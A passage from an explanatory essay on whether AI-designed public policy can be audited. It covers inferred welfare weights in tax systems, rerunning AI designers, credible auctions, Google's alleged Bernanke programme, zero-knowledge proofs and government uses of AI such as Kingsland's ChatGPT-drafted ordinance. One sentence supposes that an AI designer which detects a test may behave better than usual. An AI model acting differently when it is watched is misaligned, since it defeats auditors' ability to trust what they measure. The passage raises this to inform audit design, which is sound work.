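| The same, plus health insurance contributions | Positive | Negative for about the richest 5% | about 0.35 |

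These figures are for single workers, but the results for all households were similar. The French state could appear to care about everyone or to want the rich poorer, depending on two choices the researchers had to make. Bourguignon and Spadaro gave three explanations for the negative weights. The government may have underestimated how strongly people respond to taxes, it may really have given the rich a negative weight, or it may not have been maximising any such welfare function. They thought the last two more likely and found this reassuring, since real tax systems may come more from political struggle than from a well-defined objective.

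They also proved that, under mild conditions, any tax schedule is consistent with non-negative weights on everybody if the elasticity is low enough. This should worry anyone who hopes to catch a dishonest government this way. They cite a related proof by Philippe Choné and Guy Laroque that any schedule is the best one for the worst-off under some distribution of abilities.

### What Dutch parties promised and what their plans implied

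Political parties announce whom they want to help, so researchers can compare their stated goals with the goals their tax plans imply. The Netherlands has unusually good data for this. Before every national election since 1986, the non-partisan CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis has calculated the effects of the parties' programmes, which the parties submit voluntarily and in great detail. The plans also matter after the vote, since 92% of the measures in the 2012 coalition agreement had appeared in election programmes.

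*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) calculates the weights implied by four parties' plans for the 2002 election. It uses the CPB's estimates of how people respond to taxes, which the parties had at the time. The last column of the table, from the paper's online appendix, shows how far each plan moved the weights from those of the existing tax system, as a share of the variance in the existing weights.

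| Party | Some of its proposals | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party | 72% tax rate above €213,358, benefits up by 5% | 13.6% |
| Labour Party | Tax credit for workers withdrawn at higher incomes | 2.5% |
| Christian Democrats | Income-dependent subsidies for health care and children | 5.1% |
| Conservative liberals | Top tax rate cut by 3 percentage points | 1.8% |

As expected, the left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties did. But the differences were small compared with the campaign rhetoric, and all four parties gave the most weight to people on middle incomes. In the existing system, the weights rose from the poorest workers up to about the 25th percentile of earnings, stayed level until about the median and then fell, ending slightly below zero at the top.

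The weight on the middle comes largely from low tax rates on low earnings. Middle earners also pay those rates on the first part of their income, so a low rate at the bottom saves them money. A government that cared most about the poorest would usually give them a large benefit and withdraw it quickly as they earned more. The Socialist Party's plan raised the weight on people without jobs, but it also included a tax credit withdrawn just above the minimum wage, which increased the weight on people near the middle relative to the working poor. The two right-wing parties' plans reduced the gap between the weights on those last two groups.

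The result about the middle held when Jacobs and colleagues made every response to taxes 50% stronger or weaker. The negative weight on the rich disappeared when they made the responses weaker, because this raises the tax rate at which the formula gives a weight of zero. With their values for the top of the Dutch income distribution, an $a$ of about 3.2 and an elasticity of about 0.25, that rate is 56%. If the rich respond half as strongly, it is 72%.

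Jacobs and colleagues call their results "political weights" because they combine what a party values with what it thinks will win votes or help it join a coalition. The weights therefore don't show that the Socialist Party secretly preferred the middle class, since a party that only wanted middle-class votes could submit the same plan. Some of the weights are also hard to take literally. The Socialist Party wanted to end a child subsidy at an income of €90,000, which implies that it cared much more about families just below that line than about families just above it, but it more likely wanted a simple cut-off.

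Mistakes can also produce misleading weights. In *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*, an earlier version of the study, Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016) point out that politicians may confuse the tax rate on an extra euro with the average rate on all income. Outsiders could then learn little from the weights about what the politicians wanted.

The method finds large differences between some governments. Jacobs and colleagues cite studies in which top earners in the United States since the Reagan administration had weights not much below those of average earners, while top earners in Denmark and France had negative weights. So the method can give a rough idea of whom a tax system favours, even if it can't establish why.

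### Three earners, and then a fourth citizen

The flat tax on three people shows both the use and the danger of this kind of inference. Give the three earners weights $g_i$ that add up to 1, and let $A = \sum_i g_i w_i^2$ be the weighted average of their squared wages, which are 1, 4 and 16. The unweighted average is 7. If a tax rate $t$ is the best one for these weights, then

$$A = \frac{7(1-2t)}{1-t}.$$

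An auditor who sees only the rate can calculate $A$ and look for weights that produce it.

| Tax rate | Implied $A$ | Weights that would explain it (poorest, middle, richest) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | equal weights, or 0, 3/4 and 1/4 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0, 1 and 0, or 0.8, 0 and 0.2 |
| 0.46 (6/13) | 1 | 1, 0 and 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | none |

A single tax rate is too little information to identify the weights a policy-maker places on three earners. A rate of 0 suits a utilitarian who values everybody equally, but it also suits an official who ignores the poorest earner. An official who sets a rate of 0.30 could care only about the middle earner, or only about the other two. A schedule with many brackets would reveal more, which is why economists study whole tax systems.

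The rate of 0.50 seems more suspicious. A weighted average of 1, 4 and 16 can be 0 only if some citizen has a negative weight, so ordinary concern for these citizens can't explain the rate. But 0.50 is the rate that raises the most revenue, so an auditor should suspect that the official wants the money for its own sake.

This suspicion depends on the elasticity, which is 1 in the example. With another elasticity $e$ and the same incomes in the absence of tax, the formula becomes

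$$A = 7\left(1 - \frac{e\,t}{1-t}\right).$$

If $e$ is 0.5, a rate of 0.50 implies an $A$ of 3.5, which many sets of positive weights can explain. The official would appear to have a moderate preference for helping the poor. The case against him holds only if $e$ is above 6/7, or about 0.86.

The answer also depends on whom the auditor counts. Suppose a fourth citizen cannot work and lives entirely on her share of the revenue, which is $21t(1-t)/4$. Her share is largest at a rate of 0.50, where she receives 1.31. An official who promised to help the poorest and set that rate has kept his promise, but an auditor who surveyed only workers would wrongly accuse him of breaking it.

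A real auditor could easily make this error. Bourguignon and Spadaro dropped households that had no income or got more than a tenth of their income from sources other than work, which left 5,527 of 10,214 households. Jacobs and colleagues used Dutch earnings data that covered only employees, though they calculated a separate weight for people without jobs.

With four citizens, the tax rate no longer distinguishes an official who wants to help the poorest from one who wants to pocket the revenue, because both choose 0.50. But the citizen who cannot work receives 1.31 from the honest official and nothing from the thief, so an auditor can tell them apart by comparing the tax collected with the payments made and asking a sample of citizens what they received. If all the money arrives, the poorest citizen loses nothing even if the official secretly wants revenue. Following the money is harder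 when the government spends it on contracts, because an official can hide a gift to a friend in an inflated price for a road.

### The same problem in machine learning

Computer scientists face a similar task when they want a machine to learn a goal by watching someone pursue it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour, such as a person's driving, and searches for a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Inverse optimal taxation likewise searches for a goal that would make a government's taxes the best available.

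Both methods also have what researchers call an identification problem, meaning that different goals can fit the same behaviour equally well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 published some of the first algorithms for inferring goals from behaviour, noted that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. An official who cared about nothing would likewise have no reason to prefer one tax rate to another, so any rate they chose would be consistent with their indifference.

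It is harder to infer an official's goal from a policy if the official might make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we cannot separate what people want from how they go wrong in pursuing it by looking at behaviour alone, even if we choose the simplest explanation. In the economy of three earners, an official who sets a rate of 0.50 may want revenue and understand the economy perfectly. He may also want to help the poorest earner and believe that people respond to taxes about 14% less strongly than they do, which would make 0.50 seem best for her. The auditor could use records from before the decision to tell which explanation is right.

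Watching the same decision-maker in different situations also helps. If the three wages were 2, 2 and 3, the best rate for the poorest would be 0.23, while the rate that raises the most revenue would still be 0.50, so the two aims would be easy to tell apart. Auditors can run a minister's AI designer, with its written objective, on as many invented economies as they like, which they can't do with the minister himself. They should choose economies in which the stated goal and the suspected one lead to very different policies. The economies should also resemble real ones, because a designer that detects a test may behave better than usual.

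### Rerunning the designer

Auditors who can run the designer can also ask a more direct question than which goal fits the policy. They can give the designer the stated goal and see whether it finds something better than what the government adopted. The audit would go as follows:

1. The auditors turn the stated goal into a formula, ideally one that officials agreed to in advance.
2. They run the designer on this formula several times, since a single search may miss good policies.
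3. They score the adopted policy and the new proposals on the formula, using the same simulator.
4. If the adopted policy falls well short, they ask the officials to explain why.

It is better to compare the policies' scores than the policies themselves. Suppose the official in the three-earner economy has promised to help the poorest earner, and the rerun gives a rate of 0.46. Adopting 0.50 instead would lower that earner's utility by only 0.5%, which hardly justifies an inquiry. A rate of 0.28 would lower it by 11% and a rate of 0 by 73%, and losses that large call for an explanation. There may be a good one, such as an amendment by the legislature or another promise by the official that conflicts with this one.

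The auditors need access to the exact version of the designer, its standing instructions, the simulator, the data and enough computing power. They also need to know which rules the search was allowed to consider. If officials limited the search to rates of 0.2 or less, a rerun with the same limit would find nothing wrong, so the auditors should repeat the search without the limit. They should also try a designer from another supplier. If the original designer favours low taxes whatever its instructions, it will favour them in the rerun too, and the adopted policy will look better than it is.

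The Dutch arrangement is a partial precedent. The CPB is independent, has its own models and scores each party's plan before an election. An AI designer might make it practical to search for the plan that would best serve each party's stated goals, which the CPB does not do. Parties already accept the CPB's judgement, and gaining that acceptance is probably harder than doing the computing.

#### How a policy-maker could pass the audit

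A policy-maker may be able to favour his friends without scoring badly, because many policies serve the stated goal almost equally well. In the three-earner economy, every rate from 0.41 to 0.51 gives the poorest earner within 1% of the best she can get, but the richest earner's utility is 22% higher at 0.41 (4.48) than at 0.51 (3.67). An official who wanted to please the richest earner could pick 0.41 and still pass an audit that tolerated an error of 1%. A schedule with seven brackets would give him far more room to do this. The audit can limit how much he sacrifices the stated goal, but it does little to stop him from choosing among near-equal policies for private reasons. The auditors could at least publish a range of near-best policies and show who gains from the one he chose.

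Outsiders may also be unable to check a policy because the data behind it are secret. Tax records are confidential for good reasons, and a government may refuse to share them or may release a sample that leaves out awkward cases. Letting approved auditors work with the full records on government premises would help, but even full access cannot correct data that were misleading from the start. If the richest group had distorted the earlier tax trial by working less, a rerun on the same data would again produce a recommendation of 29% instead of 50%.

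A slanted simulator may be the easiest way to cheat, because experts disagree about what an accurate one would look like. Bourguignon and Spadaro cite estimates of the elasticity between 1 and 3 from a 1986 American tax reform, later American estimates of 0.7 and 0.4, and a French estimate of about 0.1. Suppose the true elasticity in the three-earner economy is 1, but the official has the simulator built to assume 3. The rate that is best for the poorest earner then appears to be 0.22. The designer proposes it, the official adopts it, and the rerun confirms it. In reality, the poorest earner's utility is 1.51 instead of 1.885, and the richest earner's is 6.05 instead of 4.06. The official can defend the assumption by citing a published estimate.

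A simulator can also distort policy without anyone intending it. Zoutman and colleagues suggest that Dutch parties set such high top tax rates partly because the CPB's estimates of a plan's effect on the budget left out changes in people's behaviour. In those estimates, a higher top rate always brought in more money, even if in practice it would reduce revenue.

Auditors therefore need to test the simulator as well as the policy. They can rerun the search with several plausible elasticities and see whether the adopted policy does well only under the one officials chose. They can also compare the simulator's forecasts with what happens. If the simulator predicts that a rate of 0.22 will cut total income by 53%, as an elasticity of 3 implies, and income falls by only 22%, the error will be obvious within a year or so. People will have lived under the policy in the meantime, but the government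 will find it harder to use the same assumption again.

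## Can it be proved that the announced rule is the rule that runs?

Auditors can rerun an AI designer to find out whether a better policy was available, but they also need to know whether officials apply the policy they announced. For example, a seller in Vickrey's auction can choose a good rule and then break it by opening the envelopes and inventing a rival bid.

Suppose two bidders' valuations of an item are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. In an honest second-price auction, both bid their valuations and the seller receives the lower bid, which averages 33. If the seller always invents a bid just below the top one, she receives almost the higher valuation, which averages 67, so cheating doubles her revenue for as long as bidders trust her. Once they expect her to cheat, they bid as if the winner pays her own bid, each offering half her valuation. The average price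 then falls back to 33, so the seller gains nothing by cheating, and bidders can no longer simply bid what the item is worth to them.

### Auctions that a seller has no reason to rig

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies which auctions a seller would run honestly without supervision. The seller talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules only in ways that leave every bidder with an innocent explanation for what he sees. For example, if the winner is supposed to pay the second-highest bid, a bidder who offers $100 and pays $99 can believe that somebody else bid $99. An auction is credible if no such deviation would benefit the seller.

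The worry that an auctioneer might not follow the announced rule is realistic. Akbarpour and Li note that Christie's and Sotheby's can legally call out fake bids to make demand look higher. They also quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

An auction that maximises revenue can have any two of three properties but not all three. The proof assumes that only winners pay and that bidders' private valuations come from the same distribution.

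| Auction | Each bidder makes one sealed bid | Honest bidding is always best | Seller has no reason to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winner pays second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending price | No | Yes | Yes |

If winners pay their own bids, the seller gains nothing by inventing a rival bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder is left. A seller who fakes a rival to push the price higher risks losing the sale, because the seller doesn't know when the last bidder will quit. Suppose the only rival drops out at 60, and the remaining bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. Selling immediately brings in 60. Pushing the price to 70 succeeds three times in four, for an average of 52.5. At lower prices, bluffing can be profitable. Going from 40 to 50 succeeds five times in six and brings in 41.7 on average.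 The revenue-maximising auction removes that incentive by starting at 50.

These results depend on what the seller wants, so an auction that is credible when the seller wants revenue may not be credible when a corrupt official runs it. For example, an official who sells hospital licences and wants a friend to win can cheat even when winners pay their own bids. He can tell the highest bidder that someone else offered more, and the bidder cannot check.

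Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, showed that if the seller has private information about her costs, no sealed-bid auction is both optimal and credible. She can manipulate the minimum price, and bidders who don't know her costs can't tell that she has. An ascending auction can still be both optimal and credible.

Cryptography offers a way around the trilemma. Bidders first publish their bids in a locked form, with a deposit, and unlock them only after everyone has bid. The seller can still plant false bids, but she must do so before she sees the real ones, and she loses the deposit on any that she refuses to unlock. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that this design has been extended to any public broadcast channel and to some sales of several items, but that it provably stops being credible for more complicated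 sales.

### Project Bernanke

A lawsuit against Google shows how hard it can be to notice that a rule has changed. Google's exchange, AdX, auctions advertising space on websites. Judge P. Kevin Castel's order in *Texas v. Google* (2022) sets out the allegation by Texas and other states that Google publicly described AdX as a second-price auction from 2010 to 2019 while running a secret programme called Bernanke. By the states' account, if the top three bids were $15, $12 and $11, the winning advertiser paid $12, as in a second-price auction, but the publisher's payment was based on the $11 bid. They alleged that Google put the difference into a pool that it used to raise its own advertising clients' bids.

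The states alleged that some publishers lost as much as 40% of their revenue and that the programme increased AdX's revenue by $230 million a year. They also described a variant called Bell, which paid less to publishers that refused to give AdX the first chance to buy their space.

Castel did not decide in 2022 whether the allegations were true. At that stage a judge assumes they are and asks whether they would break the law. He let the states pursue claims that Bernanke harmed competition among ad exchanges and among buying tools for small advertisers. But he held that misleading and underpaying publishers is not enough to violate antitrust law, which protects competition. For the same reason, he rejected a claim about another alleged practice, where an advertiser who had bid $15 would face a minimum price of $14.90 in the next auction. A company can therefore break its announced auction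 rules without violating antitrust law, although laws against deception may still apply.

In a separate case brought by the US Department of Justice, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised ad exchanges and the servers that publishers use to sell space. She did not find a monopoly in advertisers' buying tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* (2025). Castel (2025) summarised her findings, which concerned Google's monopoly power and its tying of the exchange to its ad server, in *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. He accepted that a version of Bernanke was in place in 2016, but still called it "allegedly anticompetitive". He also refused to let one advertiser sue on behalf of the others, partly because prices under Bernanke varied too much for an average to show who had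 been harmed. Neither his rulings nor the findings he summarised confirm the states' figures for what the programme cost publishers.

The remedy in the Google ad-tech case leaves outsiders dependent on Google's description of its auctions. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Brinkema rejected a proposal to publish the code that makes the final decision in the ad server's auction. An expert had estimated at trial that the work would take 24 months. She instead ordered changes to Google's conduct, including closer integration with rival products (Department of Justice, 2026).

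If the states' account is right, publishers and advertisers could have exposed the programme by comparing records. An advertiser who paid $12 and a publisher whose payment was based on $11 could each find an innocent explanation for their own figure, and would see the gap only by comparing the two. Taxpayers and benefit claimants are in a similar position when each sees only their own case.

### Tests that bidders can run

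A bidder who takes part in many auctions can check for cheating without outside help by experimenting with her own bids. Sébastien Lahaie and colleagues proposed tests of this kind for display advertising in 2018. The bidder lowers a random selection of her bids and sees whether this leaves her better off, which it shouldn't if honest bidding is the best strategy.

Suppose each item is worth 100 to her and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The table compares an honest second-price auction with two dishonest versions.

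| What she pays when she wins | Average gain if she bids 100 | Average gain if she bids 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rival bid | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Halfway between that bid and her own | 25.0 | 29.3 |
| Her own bid | 0 | 9.0 |

Lowering her bids costs the bidder a little in the honest auction but helps her in both dishonest ones, so a long enough experiment would reveal the cheating. But nobody can run that experiment when a ministry sells radio licences only once in ten years. The bidder must also watch for delayed effects, since a high bid now might raise the minimum price she faces in later auctions.

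Even a long experiment detects only rules that reward dishonest bidding. Suppose an official secretly adds 20 to his friend's bid. Everyone else has to beat the inflated bid and pays that amount if they win. Their own bids still don't affect what they pay, so honesty is still their best strategy and the experiment detects nothing. Advertisers running this kind of test would also have missed Bernanke in its simplest form, because the winner still paid the second-highest bid.

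### Proofs about the rule itself

People who have the rule can examine it directly instead of inferring it from outcomes. But for auctions designed by neural networks such as RegretNet, training can miss the most profitable lie, so the true gain from lying may be larger than the reported regret.

In 2020, Michael Curry and colleagues showed how to prove an upper limit on what a bidder can gain by lying. They built auction networks from operations that an exact solver can represent, then used the solver to check every possible false bid. If training finds a false bid that gains the bidder 0.5, and the solver proves that no false bid gains more than 0.8, the maximum gain is between 0.5 and 0.8. But each proof covers only one combination of the bidders' true valuations, out of a vast number of possible combinations.

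Formal verification can cover them all. Somebody writes a mathematical proof that a rule or program has a certain property, and software checks every step. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, give a small rule for which this matters. A seller sets two prices, $s^1$ and $s^2$, and a buyer reports her valuation $v$:

- If $v/2$ is below $s^1$, she gets nothing and pays nothing.
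- Otherwise, if $v/2$ is below $s^2$, she pays $s^1$ for a 50% chance of getting the item.
- Otherwise, she pays $s^1+s^2$ and gets the item for certain.

Suppose $s^1$ is 40 and $s^2$ is 30. A buyer who values the item at 75 gets nothing if she is honest, because half her valuation is 37.5, which is less than 40. If she claims to value it at 80, she gets it for 70 and gains 5. Only buyers with valuations between 70 and 80 can gain by lying, so someone who tested the rule only at multiples of 10 would conclude that it was sound. Canetti and colleagues prove that honesty is always best exactly when $s^1$ is no greater than $s^2$.

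The same approach could help with public policy. A benefit with 30 yes-or-no conditions distinguishes about a billion types of household, too many to test one by one. A proof could still show that no household loses money by earning one euro more, if that is true, but the agency's computers might run a different version of the rule from the one in the proof.

### Committing to a rule without showing it

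The simplest way to let people check a tax is to publish the schedule. Taxpayers can then calculate what they owe and complain if the bill is wrong. But some rules lose their value once people know them. For example, a tax authority wants to hide how it selects returns for audit so that people can't avoid being selected, and a seller may want to hide her minimum price.

She could entrust the secret to someone else, but that person may not keep it. Canetti and colleagues retell how the poet Goethe gave his lawyer a sealed minimum price for a manuscript and asked his publisher to make an offer. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

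They designed a procedure that needs no lawyer:

1. The designer publishes a string of numbers that fixes the rule without revealing it. She adds a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden rule has certain properties, such as that honest reports are always best and nobody loses by taking part.
2. Participants check the proof and send in their reports.
3. The designer announces the outcome, with a second proof that the hidden rule produces this outcome from these reports.

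A zero-knowledge proof shows people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The participants never see the rule, but they will almost certainly notice if the designer changes it after the first step.

#### How to lock a price

Suppose the rule is just a price. The seller writes it in binary and locks each digit separately. Everyone knows two numbers, $g$ and $h$, and a prime $q$. To lock a 0, she picks a secret exponent $\rho$ and publishes the remainder when $g^{\rho}$ is divided by $q$. To lock a 1, she does the same with $h^{\rho}$.

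For example, let $q=23$, $g=2$ and $h=3$. Both $2^5=32$ and $3^2=9$ leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, so a buyer who sees 9 can't tell which digit it hides. With numbers this small, a dishonest seller could find both exponents and later claim either digit. When $q$ is a suitable prime with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find both exponents on an ordinary computer, so she can unlock each digit in only one way.

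Suppose the price is 12, or 1100 in binary, and the buyer says the item is worth 9 to her. The seller has to show that the price is at least 10 without revealing the exact price. A four-digit binary number is at least 10 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the next two digits is 1. The seller therefore proves that she locked a 1 in the first place and a 1 in the second or third, without saying which. The buyer learns only that the price is above 9.

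Canetti and colleagues extend this to a second-price auction with a hidden minimum price. If the minimum is 12, the bidders learn the following.

| Two highest bids | Result | What bidders learn about the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 5 | No sale | It is above 9 |
| 14 and 9 | Sale at 12 | It is 12 |
| 15 and 13 | Sale at 13 | It is at most 13 |

The seller can no longer raise the minimum after seeing the bids. But she can still ask a cousin to bid, and the proof will correctly show that the rule gave the right result for a set of bids that includes the cousin's.

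The small examples need so little computing that they could run on a smartwatch. Canetti and colleagues also prove that the method works for any rule that a computer can run, under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The computing required grows roughly in proportion to the length of the rule and its proof and to the time the rule takes to run. That is encouraging, but a ministry can't work out from it how many hours it would need to prove a pension calculation.

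#### An honest rule with a hidden goal

The procedure can also hide the designer's goal. Canetti and colleagues say that a designer may want to keep private, among other things, whether her rule maximises welfare or revenue.

This is a serious limitation for a government. Take the painting that a buyer values at either 10 or 4. An official announces that he will price it so that any buyer who wants it can have it, which requires a price of 4 or less. He then locks in a hidden price of 10 to raise more money. At either price, the buyer does best by reporting her valuation honestly and never has to pay more than the painting is worth to her, so the official's first proof is valid. A buyer who values the painting at 4 doesn't get it, and the second proof confirms that the hidden price was above 4. The official has followed the hidden rule honestly, but that rule serves a different goal from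 the one he announced.

The public could prevent this by also demanding a proof that the price is at most 4. The method works for any property that somebody can state precisely and prove, including compliance with a law. Canetti and colleagues suggest that companies could use it to satisfy antitrust regulators without revealing trade secrets, and mention a claim that Google altered minimum prices in its auctions. They acknowledge that the method can't check whether a rule respects the spirit of a law.

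The choice of which properties to prove matters a great deal. The US tax authority could have proved that its audit formula did not use race, even though it audited Black taxpayers far more often than everyone else. Requiring it to prove that the formula targeted total unpaid tax would have been much more informative, because the agency could not have done so.

Cryptography reveals that an official has broken his commitment, but someone else has to punish him. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, citizens already see everything the politician does and still have to pay him not to seize the economy's output, so better proofs would not reduce that payment. Better proofs help when an official would otherwise go unpunished because nobody could see him cheat.

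### Could a government prove that it pursued the stated goal?

To prove that a policy came from an honest search, a government would have to lock in the objective, the simulator, the data and the AI designer before the search begins. It would then have to prove that the designer carried out each step as specified, that the government adopted the winning policy and that it didn't secretly run the search many times. Repeated searches matter because many tax rates can serve the stated goal almost equally well. If random choices make the results differ slightly, an official could repeat the search until it produced the rate his friends like best. Using random numbers from a public source, drawn after the government has locked everything in, would prevent him from choosing the result this way.

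#### Proving the search

Researchers can prove that a particular neural network produced a given output, but the proof takes far longer than the original computation. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could generate a proof for a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025, Wenjie Qu and colleagues brought the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, below 25 seconds.

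At 15 minutes per proof, a ministry could easily prove that a given model wrote a given proposal. Proving a whole search would take much longer. The LLM Economist had 100 simulated workers and tax years of up to 128 steps. If every worker replied at every step, a 128-step tax year would involve 12,800 replies, and proving them one after another would take 133 days.

Proving how a model was trained takes even more computation. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. A planner like the AI Economist's would also need proofs for the simulated economy it trained in, which ran for more than 30 million steps. Faster methods and more computers can shorten these times, so the figures are only a rough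 guide to the scale of the problem.

Spot checks would take much less work. The government could lock in a complete record of the search and let auditors pick steps at random to verify. If 1% of the steps were false, checking 300 would expose at least one 95% of the time. Random checks would probably miss a single false step, so the auditors should always check the most important steps, such as the final choice of policy.

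If nothing needs to be secret, the government can publish the code and data and let others repeat the search. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra work mainly when the data are confidential, as tax records are.

#### Proving the result

It is sometimes possible to prove that a policy is the best one without proving anything about the search. The seller of the painting had to choose the probabilities $x_H$ and $x_L$ of selling to a buyer with a high or low valuation, and the payments $p_H$ and $p_L$. The best rule for revenue earned 5 on average. Anyone can confirm that no other rule earns more:

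$$\tfrac12 p_H+\tfrac12 p_L\ \le\ 5x_H-5x_L+p_L\ \le\ 5x_H-x_L\ \le\ 5.$$

The first step holds because a buyer with the high valuation must not gain by claiming the low one. The second holds because a buyer with the low valuation must not pay more than the painting is worth to her, and the third because $x_H$ can't exceed 1 and $x_L$ can't be negative. These steps hold regardless of who found the rule, how long they searched or what they secretly wanted.

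Every problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and a best solution has a short proof of this kind. An official who claimed to be maximising the value created by the sale could not produce one for a price of 10, because that price creates an average value of 5, while a price of 4 creates 7. A government should publish the proof with any policy of this sort.

No comparable shortcut exists for a tax schedule that a neural network found by trial and error in a complicated simulation. Even if a government could prove each schedule's score in one second, comparing all 1.8 billion seven-bracket schedules would take 57 years. The government could instead prove that the adopted schedule scores higher than every rival on a list, ideally one that its opponents had helped to write. This would make it harder for a minister to ignore a better schedule that opponents had already found, though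 it would not show that the adopted schedule was the best.

### The formula and the facts

Even if a government proves every step from the locked objective to the adopted policy, it can't prove that the stated goal was translated well into that objective. For example, a formula that maximises the utility of the poorest worker leaves out a citizen who can't work. No proof can show that "the poorest" was supposed to include her, because that depends on what the public understood by the promise.

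A proof also takes its inputs as given. If officials make the simulator exaggerate how strongly people respond to taxes, they can validly prove that a low rate is best for the poorest earner in the simulated economy, even though a higher rate would help her more in the real one.

A statistics office can digitally sign its data so that anyone can check that nobody altered the figures before they reached the simulator. But when the richest group distorted the tax trial by working less, its members actually earned less. The office would have signed accurate records of their income, and the designer would still have been misled.

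## Which laws hold officials to account when AI helps write the rules?

A cryptographic proof can show that officials followed a rule, but not why they chose it. Courts can sometimes find the real reason by comparing the reasons officials gave with the records they kept. By late 2026, governments were using AI to write some of those stated reasons and some of the rules.

### What governments use AI for

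There is no public evidence that any government in the table below gives an AI designer a formula for social welfare and adopts whichever policy scores highest on it. Most use language models to draft text or analyse material such as public comments. A few let the AI recommend a decision, which gives it more influence over whose goals the policy serves.

| Government body | What the AI does, or is meant to do | Role |
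|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Draft proposed rules and sort public comments | Drafting and analysis |
| US Department of Housing and Urban Development | Pick out regulations to repeal | Analysis, close to choice |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Judge whether each comment supports a proposed rule | Analysis |
| City of Kingsland, Georgia | Write ordinances and policies | Drafting |
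| Albania | Judge bids for public contracts | Choice, but of contractors |
| United Arab Emirates | Draft laws and suggest amendments | Drafting and analysis |

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. At a demonstration, a presenter put Gemini's share of the work at 80–90%, although Gemini's sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one of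 them attributed the claim to marketing.

A tool called SweetREX comes closer to choosing policy. According to Skerry (2026) in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, built it to find sections of regulations that no statute requires and to speed up their removal. DOGE used it on more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. As the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes, employees who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify themselves in writing, so accepting it was easiest for a busy official. SweetREX has a written objective of a kind, a legal test that takes no account of anyone's well-being. The administration's stated goal was prosperity, and it aimed to eliminate half of all federal rules. The number of rules repealed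 is a poor proxy for prosperity, because removing a useful safety standard counts the same as removing a pointless form.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the "minister" for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella. Diella is supposed to apply criteria to bids, so an official can still write criteria that favor a friend. That December, the head of the state agency that developed Diella came under investigation for rigging tenders, an example of Hurwicz's problem of who guards the guardians.

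The United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. Its planned system would connect laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects on people and the economy, and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Of these projects, it most resembles an AI designer, because it would propose changes based on measured effects. Someone would have to decide which effects count as good, and citizens cannot vote their rulers out if they disagree with that decision.

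### The Kingsland logs

The most detailed record of AI-assisted lawmaking comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people. In more than 150 requests, the reporter Steven Hsieh asked over 120 local governments for chatbot sessions they had used to help write laws. Some refused, citing legal privileges, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions, which Hsieh described in *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026).

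In December 2025, Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no standards for one. He asked ChatGPT to rewrite another Georgia county's proposed regulations for his city. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and it wrote and edited most of the final ordinance. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 less than three months later, and one member praised whoever had put it together. Nobody had told the council about the AI, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Some other texts that went on the agenda were produced in a three-minute session.

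The ordinance had mistakes that a careful local reader could have caught. Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, writes that it used a zoning district the city reportedly does not have, and that the water superintendent did not recognise one of its fees and called another an error. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

By then, a landowner had applied to rezone about 700 acres for a technology park, and residents were angry. The city had not held a public hearing required by state law, according to *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026). While working on replies to residents, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

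That request suggests he wanted to play down a breach of procedure, but nothing reported from the logs suggests he wanted the ordinance itself to serve a private aim. His first prompt fits his stated goal of setting standards before a data centre arrived. Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written when it needs no editing. Kingsland therefore looks like a case of haste, and outsiders can say so with some confidence only because they have the logs.

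### How American courts test an agency's reasons

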